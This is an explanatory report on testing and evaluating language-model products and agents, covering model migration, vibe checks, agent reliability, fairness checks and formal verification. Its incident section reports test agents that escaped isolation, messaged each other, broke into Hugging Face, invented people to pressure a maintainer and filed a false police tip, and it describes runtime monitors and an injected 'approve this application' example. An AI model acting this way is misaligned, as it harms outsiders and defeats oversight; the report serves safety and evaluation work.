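A team that rents its model has to repeat this work on the provider's timetable. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines 5,139 public code changes on GitHub that replaced a model or service which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired or scheduled for retirement. Among the replacements for models or services that had been shut down by the time of the study, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown. Some of those applications were probably idle rather than broken. But one that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, because its code hid the error caused by the missing model and returned a fixed reply.

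Few developers who replaced one language model with another left signs of having tested the new one. Only 4.5% of the messages describing these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, which is a set of tests that checks whether existing features still work. About 11% of the changes added a line of checking or evaluation code. The true rate of testing is surely higher, because a team that already had good tests could run them without leaving a trace, and many public projects are hobbies. Still, most of the changes only swapped one model name for another.

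Switching to a new model is risky even when the new model is better on average. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's average score for following instructions was 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4's, yet it did reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither perfectly nor very poorly, so there may be fewer changes in a product that does easier work.

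Whether a team sees a decline can depend on how strictly it grades. On the same instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading, but 0.04 points below when the grader overlooked small differences in format. A person reading the replies might never notice those differences, but a program expecting an exact format could fail.

Running each question once before and once after a change is not enough to find which questions got worse. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and falsely flagged 25% of those that had not.

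Model updates are more likely to break requirements that developers left out of the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compares successive versions of two model families, GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the model changed, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One small GPT-4o update made replies 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A team that never thought to ask for skimmable replies probably has no test for them either. Adding every requirement to the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew.

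Teams that already have tests can switch to a new model faster. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio describes running a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewriting the prompts that fail, and repeating until all the tests pass. It then runs a second set of tests on its current workload. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. Anthropic similarly says that teams with evaluations can upgrade in days, while teams without them need weeks. Both companies are describing their own methods or customers, and neither account includes a controlled comparison.

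### Having a result and not knowing what to fix

A failed test in ordinary code usually points to a part of the program. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had evaluation results they couldn't turn into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap. Sometimes the result was too vague to act on. For example, a young Black woman who tried one training chatbot found it patronising, although its developers had not. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

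Even a precise score can be unhelpful. A low groundedness score may come from the prompt, the model, the search step, or how these interact. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if the score came back as 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product. The best answer was that they would "monitor for trends".

van der Maden and colleagues present the gap as a new finding, though the problem is older than the name. A Microsoft interviewee in the 2024 study, whose team had no data scientist, also said they didn't know what was going wrong or how to remedy it. Makers of classifiers face it too, but they can at least add training data and retrain. A team renting a model can mostly change only what surrounds it.

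The researchers suggest deciding in advance how each likely failure would show up and what the team could adjust. They also suggest asking experts whether an answer is bad and why, and changing one thing at a time. The advice is sensible but has two practical limits. If two parts cause a fault only in combination, changing them separately may not reveal it. If the score varies from run to run, a team needs repeated runs to tell an improvement from luck.

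### Whether vibe checks are a stopgap

In a vibe check, a practitioner tries some prompts, reads the outputs and forms an impression, without a fixed measure. Twelve of the 19 interviewees began this way, and one called such checks "irreplaceable". Others were embarrassed by their methods and described them as unscientific. Van der Maden and colleagues think the embarrassment is misplaced. They argue that developers need to read and interpret outputs because language models are general-purpose, their answers vary, and users legitimately disagree about quality. They expect this need to remain even when better metrics arrive. They contrast their view with earlier studies, including the one at Microsoft, which treat reliance on manual testing as a burden or a passing phase.

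There is some evidence that informal testing picks up real differences between models. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical people who used AI every day. It found that 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had met one that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also rewrote standard coding problems to suit particular kinds of user and had LLM judges compare models' answers from that user's point of view. In a comparison between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the win rate for a simulated beginner rose from 3% to 77% after the rewriting. When the problems were reworded without being personalised, it was 6%. The best model therefore depends on who is asking and how, which a general benchmark can't show. But the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't establish that a developer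 reading a few replies would choose correctly.

Experience supports the opposing view. Anthropic says that teams building agents, systems in which a model carries out a series of actions, get surprisingly far on intuition and manual testing. It says they are "flying blind" once the product is widely used and someone reports that it feels worse after a change. For its coding product, Claude Code, Anthropic first relied on feedback from employees and users and added formal tests later. The video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading to LLM judges, which people still check from time to time.

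Vibe checks also cover too few replies to be relied on alone. A developer who reads 20 random replies and finds no faults can rule out only failure rates above about 14%. If an upgrade makes 8.3% of prompts worse, as in Xu and Wu's comparison, a sample of 20 will include one or two of them on average, and reading each reply once may not reveal the decline. The result also depends on who is reading, as the makers of the patronising chatbot found out.

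The claim that vibe checks are necessary is therefore convincing for discovering what to test, but not for estimating how often a known fault occurs or whether it has become more common. Nobody can write a test for a patronising tone until somebody has noticed it, and each new model or group of users can bring faults that no existing test covers. The interviewees who described their vibe checks most clearly were already moving from discovering faults to measuring them. One listed what he liked and disliked in the outputs and turned the list into criteria. Another, developing a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the replies aloud to hear whether they sounded like a real person, and scored each out of ten in a very large spreadsheet.

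## Testing agents that act on their own

If a benefits chatbot gives the wrong deadline, the claimant can still check it. An agent, which uses tools to act as well as answer, might close the claim and email the claimant afterwards. Reading a sample of the emails would not show whether it had closed the right claims. Testers need to watch what the agent does without letting it touch real claims.

### Judging actions

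Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that testers should examine an agent's trajectory, the record of its reasoning, the tools it used and what the tools returned. Many failures appear only there. An agent might decide a claim correctly after opening a neighbour's file, and a tester who looked only at the decision would pass the agent. An agent might also report sending a letter that never went out, so some tests inspect the files and databases it leaves behind.

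Trajectories are hard to mark right or wrong. An agent can do the same job properly using different tools in a different order, so a test that required an exact match with one good run would reject many others. Developers inspect trajectories when something breaks, but Huo and colleagues say these checks rarely become automated tests. There is also no accepted way to decide when an agent has been tested enough. For ordinary code, a team can count the share of lines that its tests run. That count reveals little about an agent, because the same few lines can lead to very different actions depending on the model's output.

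### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability s, regardless of how the other steps went, and a single mistake spoils the task. The chance of getting through n steps is then s^n:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, and fifty steps about 61% of the time. To complete fifty steps without an error 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

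The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and in practice they aren't. Models reason less well as the record of a task grows, so the fiftieth step may be less reliable than the fifth, and the true figure may be below 61%. An early mistake, such as misreading the instructions, can also affect every later step. This doesn't change the chance of a faultless run, since the run already contains a mistake, but it makes the damage larger and the cause harder to find.

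Other departures from independence help the agent. It may correct a mistake after seeing an error message, so that one mistake no longer spoils the task. Mistakes may also cluster in a few tasks. If an agent failed every step of one task in a hundred and no step of the others, it would still get 99% of its steps right and complete 99% of its tasks, however long they were.

A team can't work out how reliable an agent is on long tasks from its score on single steps. It has to run whole tasks and count each run as one test. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, a hundred faultless runs of a fifty-step task rule out only failure rates above about 3% per task, even though the agent took 5,000 steps.

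### Giving up capability for predictability

Most teams with agents in use have avoided giving them long unsupervised tasks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, keeping the survey answers about 86 systems in full or trial use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent ran for at most about ten before a person intervened, including 47% who said fewer than five.

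The interviews suggest that teams chose to limit their agents' autonomy. Sixteen of the 20 agents followed a sequence of tasks that developers had fixed in advance. One prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model decides only how to carry out each task. Another investigates faults in live computer systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Only one agent explored freely, in a sandbox isolated from live systems. Some teams also kept older models running because newer ones broke workflows that depended on the old behaviour.

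These teams gave up capability for predictability, but their agents still saved time. Interviewees whose agents took minutes to do a task said this was ten times faster than people. Caution was one reason for stopping early, but teams also set limits because of response times and the complexity of the problem.

Checkpoints also make up for missing tests. Among the 31 respondents who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Even if these respondents were a random sample, the true share relying on people could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge also used human review, for example by sending experts the judge's low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

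Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected results). They instead compared versions on live users, collected feedback and watched the agent in use. Two teams in regulated fields needed months to collect and label suitable examples. The right answer may also emerge late. The team behind the insurance agent discovers some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Having a person check the agent's work before the final step is a reasonable response, provided that the person notices the mistakes.

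The sample is skewed towards cautious teams. It leaves out agents that never reached users, and many respondents came through the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues don't present their percentages as industry-wide estimates, but they think human checkpoints may be a lasting design principle and not just a temporary fix.

### Whether the limits have lasted

Agents became much more capable in 2026, so a team that limits its agent to ten steps may now give up more of what the agent can do than it would have before. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 popular open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. In 148 of them, the agent could run commands on the host computer. Of these, 137 (93%) had some form of approval or authorisation control, and 103 (70%) had a sandbox or similar isolation.

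Developers were evidently still building in restraints, but the researchers' category is broad enough to include both a password on a programming interface and a request for the user's consent. They also found 123 projects in which an action that needs approval in ordinary use might be available without it in another mode, such as an automatic one. They describe these as cases to review, not confirmed faults. They didn't count steps, so the study can't show whether agents now run longer between checks. Developers still seem to have preferred control in 2026, but the study doesn't show how often users switch it off.

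### What tests in public code can show

Dai and colleagues also looked for tests:

| Kind of test | Projects (of 157) |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests of hostile instructions | 8 (5.1%) |

Conventional tests check the code around the model, for instance that the program saves its settings. Security tests check limits on the agent's access. For example, Browser Use, a project that lets a model operate a web browser, tests that the agent can't open forbidden sites and that passwords don't appear in the text the model receives.

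Hostile instructions are a problem specific to language models, which receive both instructions and documents as text. A claimant could upload a letter containing the sentence "approve this application", and an agent might obey it. Among the projects where the researchers thought outside text could lead to a sensitive action, 97.8% had no test for such instructions. Earlier studies found the same neglect of attacks that make classifiers give wrong answers, but a deceived agent may delete files or send them to someone.

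A project with tests may still be unsafe. The researchers recorded whether a test existed but did not measure whether it would catch a failure in use. A project can test the approval step for commands typed into one window and leave another route to the same commands unprotected. A project needs only one security test to count toward the 60.5%. Earlier research that Huo and colleagues cite found that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concerned security, performance or similar requirements. These counts come from public code, so they miss anything companies keep on their own servers.

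Dai and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which every important safeguard has a test that fails if somebody removes the safeguard. A team can check its own code by switching off the approval step and running the tests. If they all still pass, none of them was checking the approval step.

### Agents in a public office

Testing only for forbidden actions will not catch an agent that does nothing useful. In *Read and Ignore* (November 2026), Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten models the files of four imaginary public bodies: a city allocating a budget, a hospital planning staff cover, a college compiling its course catalogue and a municipality monitoring its rivers. The files contained unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision, and the researchers could use the records to check how each item should be resolved.

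With open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents opened the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half. A tester who checked only that a summary existed would have passed summaries of files the agents had not read.

Staff often give instructions that fall between these extremes, so the researchers also tried "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing". Most models did no more than before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on some of the unfinished business in 87% of its runs. In 35% of its runs, it wrote a file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong figure. No other model contradicted the records under that prompt.

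Agents in current products may not be as inactive. Most of the models were old or small, and the agents had no way to ask a person a question. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, and a real product could have passed that request on to the user. The files also stayed the same during each run, whereas an office agent might have a new email or an approaching deadline to respond to.

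The researchers' own university used the results to choose a model for an assistant that would advise applicants on admissions. Legal requirements had narrowed the choice mostly to European models. The university counted contradictory files, attempts to test the limits of the environment and invalid actions as failures. It chose Mistral Small, which had produced something in only 3.3% of open-ended runs but had never contradicted the records. Pan and colleagues' interviewees had made much the same choice a year earlier. The choice is easy to defend for an admissions office, where a confident mistake could deprive an applicant of a place, though the university would still need to test how the model answers applicants' questions.

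### Tests that reached outsiders

During 2026, tests of agents themselves affected people who had no part in them.

The most serious case began when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tasks were extremely hard, and that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages, got onto the internet, searched for answers and, in July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

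Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that agents had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials. When it was published, the company did not yet know whose agents they were. It found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users share. It rebuilt the affected machines, reported the intrusion to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model on their own computers.

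Axios later reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. Some had read public documents about the test and concluded that passing required more than a correct answer, but OpenAI's version had no such requirement. Breaking in therefore did not improve their scores.

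OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. It withdrew the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It also began requiring monitoring whenever it tests its stronger models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. California sued the company over the break-in that November.

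The agents had run without the protections OpenAI puts around its products. In later tests, the company found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is somewhat reassuring about the product, but OpenAI made the measurements itself and tested only one kind of task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later in July. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public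 software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent other people messages meant to get them to run harmful code.

The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Its general security monitoring detected the problem, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted the people affected. The institute now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. It is also adding monitoring during tests, and checks to confirm that each task can be solved in the intended way. Some prompts had wrongly implied that this task could not be solved that way, but this does not fully explain what happened, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions.

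The ten bad runs can't give a reliable failure rate because the 122 runs were not independent trials. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had influenced one another in a similar way.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic had already reviewed incidents in its own security tests. It could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but found that the model scored unusually badly on tests for recklessness and for willingness to probe boundaries, so such tests can detect at least part of the tendency.

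In the third case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. This was not a hacking task, and Haiku 4.5 was not a leading model. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and that the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes another test in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending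 them.

Anthropic disclosed both cases in its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had also built a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches a system as it works, in response to the summer's security incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the monitor looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor might well have missed the false tip, because the model was meant to be on the live web and was filling in a form as a visitor would.

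A copy of the police website would have let the model press "submit" without anyone receiving the tip. But agents may behave differently in a copy, especially a bare one. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their public offices with a nearly empty workspace, using the same models and prompts. The agents tested the limits of the empty workspace in an average of 0.87 turns per run, compared with 0.34 for the offices.

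## Finding out how people other than users are affected

The false murder tip could have misled detectives and bereaved families, who were not using the model that sent it. To find such people before release, a team has to list who the software's outputs affect. It then has to measure how often the software errs for each group, ask people in those groups what the errors would mean for them, and change or drop the design if necessary. More teams now measure errors by group than a few years ago, but they usually don't take the later steps. Measuring takes data and a developer's time, while asking people takes money, contacts outside the company and a manager willing to act on the answers.

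### One accuracy figure, two groups

Suppose a city wants a tool that reads applications for rent support and rejects people who don't qualify. Caseworkers would use it, but its decisions would affect the applicants, their children, their landlords and the charities that help with appeals.

In tests, the tool gives the right answer for 95% of applicants. The team then separates native speakers, who make up nine-tenths of applicants, from everyone else. The tool is right for 97% of the native speakers and 77% of the others, which gives the same average:

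0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

Of 10,000 applicants, 270 native speakers and 230 non-native speakers receive a wrong answer. Non-native speakers are a tenth of the applicants but receive 46% of the wrong answers, and they are nearly eight times as likely as native speakers to receive one.

The team still doesn't know how much harm this does. A family could lose its home over a wrong rejection, whereas a wrong approval costs the city money. Applicants might tell the team that they can't read the rejection letter well enough to appeal, or that an appeal takes longer than a landlord will wait. The team could then collect more examples from non-native speakers and retrain the model, or let the tool approve applications but leave every rejection to a caseworker. Leaving rejections to caseworkers would protect applicants without anyone recording their first language, but the tool would save less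 work. If it saved too little, the city could drop it.

Measures of fairness can conflict when the groups differ. Suppose 10% of applicants in the north of the city and 30% in the south don't qualify, and in both areas the tool rejects 80% of those who don't qualify and 10% of those who do. The error rates are equal, but the tool rejects 17% of applicants in the north and 31% in the south, and its rejections are correct 47% of the time in the north and 77% in the south. The team has to choose which of these rates should be the same in both areas.

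### Waiting for complaints

In 2018 few teams had a regular way to make such comparisons. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They sought out teams whose products the press had criticised for bias, so their interviewees were probably more concerned about fairness than most. Even so, most of the interviewees' teams had no measure of fairness to track. In the survey, 36% of respondents said their team gave fairness no priority at all, and 21% said it gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority.

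Teams often learned of serious problems from customers or the press. One software engineer said "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." Relying on complaints works only if the people affected know the software exists, and most of the welfare recipients Rotterdam's model ranked did not know about it.

Teams that wanted to find problems earlier had trouble deciding which groups to compare. A technical director said people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that marks essays, the division that matters may be between native and non-native speakers. Teams also lacked the knowledge to fix some of the problems they heard about. Customers complained that an image-captioning system misidentified major celebrities from some countries. One of its developers could recognize Beyoncé but not the Taiwanese celebrities, so couldn't choose pictures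 to fill the gap. Among survey respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they might have missed some.

### More testing, and some misuse

Fairness testing has probably become more routine since then. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, most practitioners interviewed before 2023 had done none or had improvised it, in one case through "water cooler conversations". Many of those in later studies described established company procedures, and some teams considered possible bias while still deciding what the model should predict. The size of the change is uncertain because different researchers interviewed different people, and some of the later interviewees were fairness specialists, who would be more likely to have such procedures.

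Free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 make the calculations easier, but developers can still misunderstand bias and how to measure it. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. A model can often infer sex from other details, such as occupation, and a team that discards the column altogether can no longer compare results for women and men. Other practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. This is easy to do because the measures conflict. For example, the makers of the rent-support tool could truthfully report equal error rates in the north and south while leaving out that southerners were almost twice as likely to be turned down.

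### Groups a team cannot identify

A team can't compare groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them. Holstein and colleagues give the example of companies that make software for American schools. School and district policies and FERPA, the federal law on student records, typically prohibit these companies from collecting each pupil's race or gender. Lenders also face restrictions on collecting and using such data.

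Some teams tried figures for whole schools or regions instead. One interviewee pointed out that a school's figures can mislead if only its gifted or its remedial pupils use the product. A team building hiring software wrote a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it too unreliable to use.

Wrong guesses about which group people belong to can make a gap in a tool's accuracy between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rent-support applicants are non-native speakers, and a program that guesses who they are is wrong for one in ten people in each group. It will label 180 applicants as non-native speakers, and half of those labels will be wrong. Suppose also that the tool being tested is 97% accurate for native speakers and 77% accurate for non-native speakers. If the program's errors are unrelated to the tool's, the tool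 will appear to be 87% accurate for non-native speakers, and the gap of 20 percentage points will appear to be about ten.

Researchers have proposed encrypting demographic data so that a company can use it only for fairness checks. Holstein and colleagues' interviewees thought the harder task would be persuading officials and the people concerned that the encryption was secure and that the benefits outweighed the risk of a leak. A couple of interviewees preferred to let people who already have the information, such as hospital staff, help correct a system without sharing that information.

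### Whether developers can guess what the public wants

A team that doesn't ask the people affected has to rely on its own sense of what matters to them. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compares practitioners' priorities with the public's. After inattentive respondents were excluded, the survey covered 516 people in a sample matched to the US census and 140 practitioners, most of them recruited through Twitter. Each person chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

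But when respondents rated values in particular settings, such as a bank's loan decisions, practitioners rated most of them, including fairness, lower than the public did, so they didn't necessarily care more about fairness. Politics explains part of the difference in priorities, since 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Practitioners were also more likely to put fairness above performance when the two conflicted, but after the researchers adjusted for politics, gender and other characteristics, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, so a team can't safely infer what people want from their experiences. The survey didn't record the reasons for respondents' choices, which prompted the interviews in *From Values to Frameworks*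 (2026).

In newer surveys, developers and the public agree more about AI's harms than about its benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world, most of them at universities, with 2023 polls of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as ways AI could harm people. But 36% of the public thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The researchers were also less concerned than the public that AI systems should explain their decisions. An explanation would matter to someone whose application for rent support had failed.

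Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, report a wider gap between practitioners and the public. In 2025 they surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Most people in both groups opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted work without consent (90% of the public and 64% of practitioners).

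In O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission for training, compared with 37% of the British public, a quarter of whom didn't know. About 25% of the researchers would let companies train without permission, similar to the 31% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners. The public samples in the two surveys differed much more. Loakman and Lin recruited theirs partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, and the two surveys worded the question differently, so the size of any gap between developers and the public over consent remains unclear.

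Even a perfect poll of the public would be a poor substitute for asking the people affected by a particular system. If the system dealt with rent support, for example, few respondents would ever have applied for it.

### Asking affected persons

Teams have involved more outsiders since 2023, but seldom people who are affected without being users. Deng and colleagues found that the outsiders companies consult most often are end users, experts in fields such as medicine, and the contractors who label training data. Companies increasingly ask users to test products and report failures, but mostly through intermediaries such as user researchers, and after the main features are settled.

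Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, asked about non-users directly. They surveyed 130 practitioners and put most of the questions about one particular system that each had worked on:

| Group | System affects them | Team involved them |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

At most, about one in three of the practitioners who knew that their system affected non-users had involved any of them, and one in seven of those who knew that it affected the general public had involved members of the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it, but so few had involved non-users or the public that the test could have missed a real difference. Kallina and colleagues recruited people for a study of stakeholder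 involvement, which probably attracted those already interested in it, so the true figures may be lower.

In *Going public* (2023), people familiar with commercial AI labs gave several reasons for not involving the public: it takes time and money, few of their colleagues had the skills to work with community groups, and nobody was clearly responsible for it. Deng and colleagues reply that companies should budget for participation and put someone in charge of it. Kallina and colleagues accept that a team can rarely involve everyone its system affects, and leave open how to choose whom to involve. Consultation doesn't always need much time or money. A city could learn a good deal about its rejection letters by talking to a few applicants and an advice charity.

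Secrecy is another obstacle. Some of the lab interviewees feared that describing their methods would give away intellectual property or damage the company's reputation, and managers are often reluctant to show outsiders unfinished features. Secrecy is less of a problem in early conversations than in later tests, because applicants can discuss what a wrongful rejection would do to them without seeing how the model works. For work that exposes company secrets, Deng and colleagues suggest vetted panels and review boards. They concede that review boards are rare and often lack authority, and that outside evaluators are not truly independent if the company pays them.

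Even a willing team may lack access to the people or data it needs. Privacy rules can stop developers from sharing patients' data with clinicians, and limits on demographic data make it harder to find people from marginalised groups. A company that makes a general-purpose model may not know whom the model will affect, because its customers decide what to build. Those customers are better placed to ask the people affected, but they may know little about how the model works.

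Some practitioners also worry about exploiting the people they consult. One of the lab interviewees recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and one of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described similar pressure. This is a good reason not to consult people for show, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. Kallina and colleagues propose that the law require companies to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed its purpose with the people it would affect. Legal duties seem to matter to those who consider them. Only 28% of the survey respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving outsiders, but those who did ranked them second.

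### Changing or dropping the design

Most teams consult outsiders too late to change much. The most common methods in Kallina and colleagues' survey were prototype testing and usability testing. None of the ten practitioners they interviewed had worked out a system's purpose with its users or with affected non-users. Management usually set the purpose, and only three interviewees had used outsiders' views to check whether the project should go ahead.

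Design changes can be simple when a team is free to make them. One team that Holstein and colleagues studied found that its image-captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". The captions became less informative, but the system could no longer make that mistake.

One web search team's image search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men, and the team experimented with showing a wider range of people. In user studies, many participants objected that the company would be manipulating the results. The studies showed what searchers preferred, but to learn how the pictures affected women and members of ethnic minorities who hoped to run a company, the team would have had to ask them.

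## Proving properties of a learned component

A formal guarantee is a proof that software will behave in a specified way for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. Applicants for rent support can tell a team how a wrong rejection would affect them, and a test set can show how often the software errs on known cases, but neither shows what it will do with a new application. Researchers can now produce formal guarantees for some neural networks, the kind of learned component used in image recognition and language models. These guarantees cover narrow ranges and simple properties, and nobody can yet produce useful ones for the language models in current products.

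### What the guarantee covers

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters (numbers set during training), adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, z), which keeps the sum z if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative.

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample, an input for which it fails.

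One widely studied condition is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, up to a distance e, if it gives every input within distance e of x the same decision as x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single number in the input. For a photograph, a distance of 1/255 lets each colour value in each pixel move one step up or down on a scale from 0 to 255. A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 3,072 such values. If each can stay the same or move one step either way, there are more than 10^1,400 possible pictures, too many to test one by one.

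Verifiers can check other conditions too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the standard language for writing conditions, in which a condition can compare two runs of the same network. A team could use it to ask for a proof that lowering a household's income never lowers its score for a benefit. Testers of tax software check thousands of pairs of related cases in this way, but a proof would cover every pair in the input range.

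### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network with two inputs and one unit decides whether to approve an application:

h = max(0, x1 − x2)

score = 2h − 0.5

The network approves when the score is above zero. One applicant has x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, so h is 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the network approves. To prove local robustness up to a distance of 0.1, we let x1 range from 0.9 to 1.1 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6.

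1. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is low and x2 is high, which gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. It is largest at 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
2. Both values are positive, so h also lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Doubling h and subtracting 0.5 gives a score between 0.1 and 0.9.

The score never reaches zero, so the decision never changes. Three steps have covered infinitely many inputs.

If each input can instead move by 0.2, the difference can fall to 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and the score to −0.3. The property fails, with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.7 as a counterexample. The lowest score within distance e of this applicant is 0.5 − 4e, so the guarantee holds for any e below 0.125.

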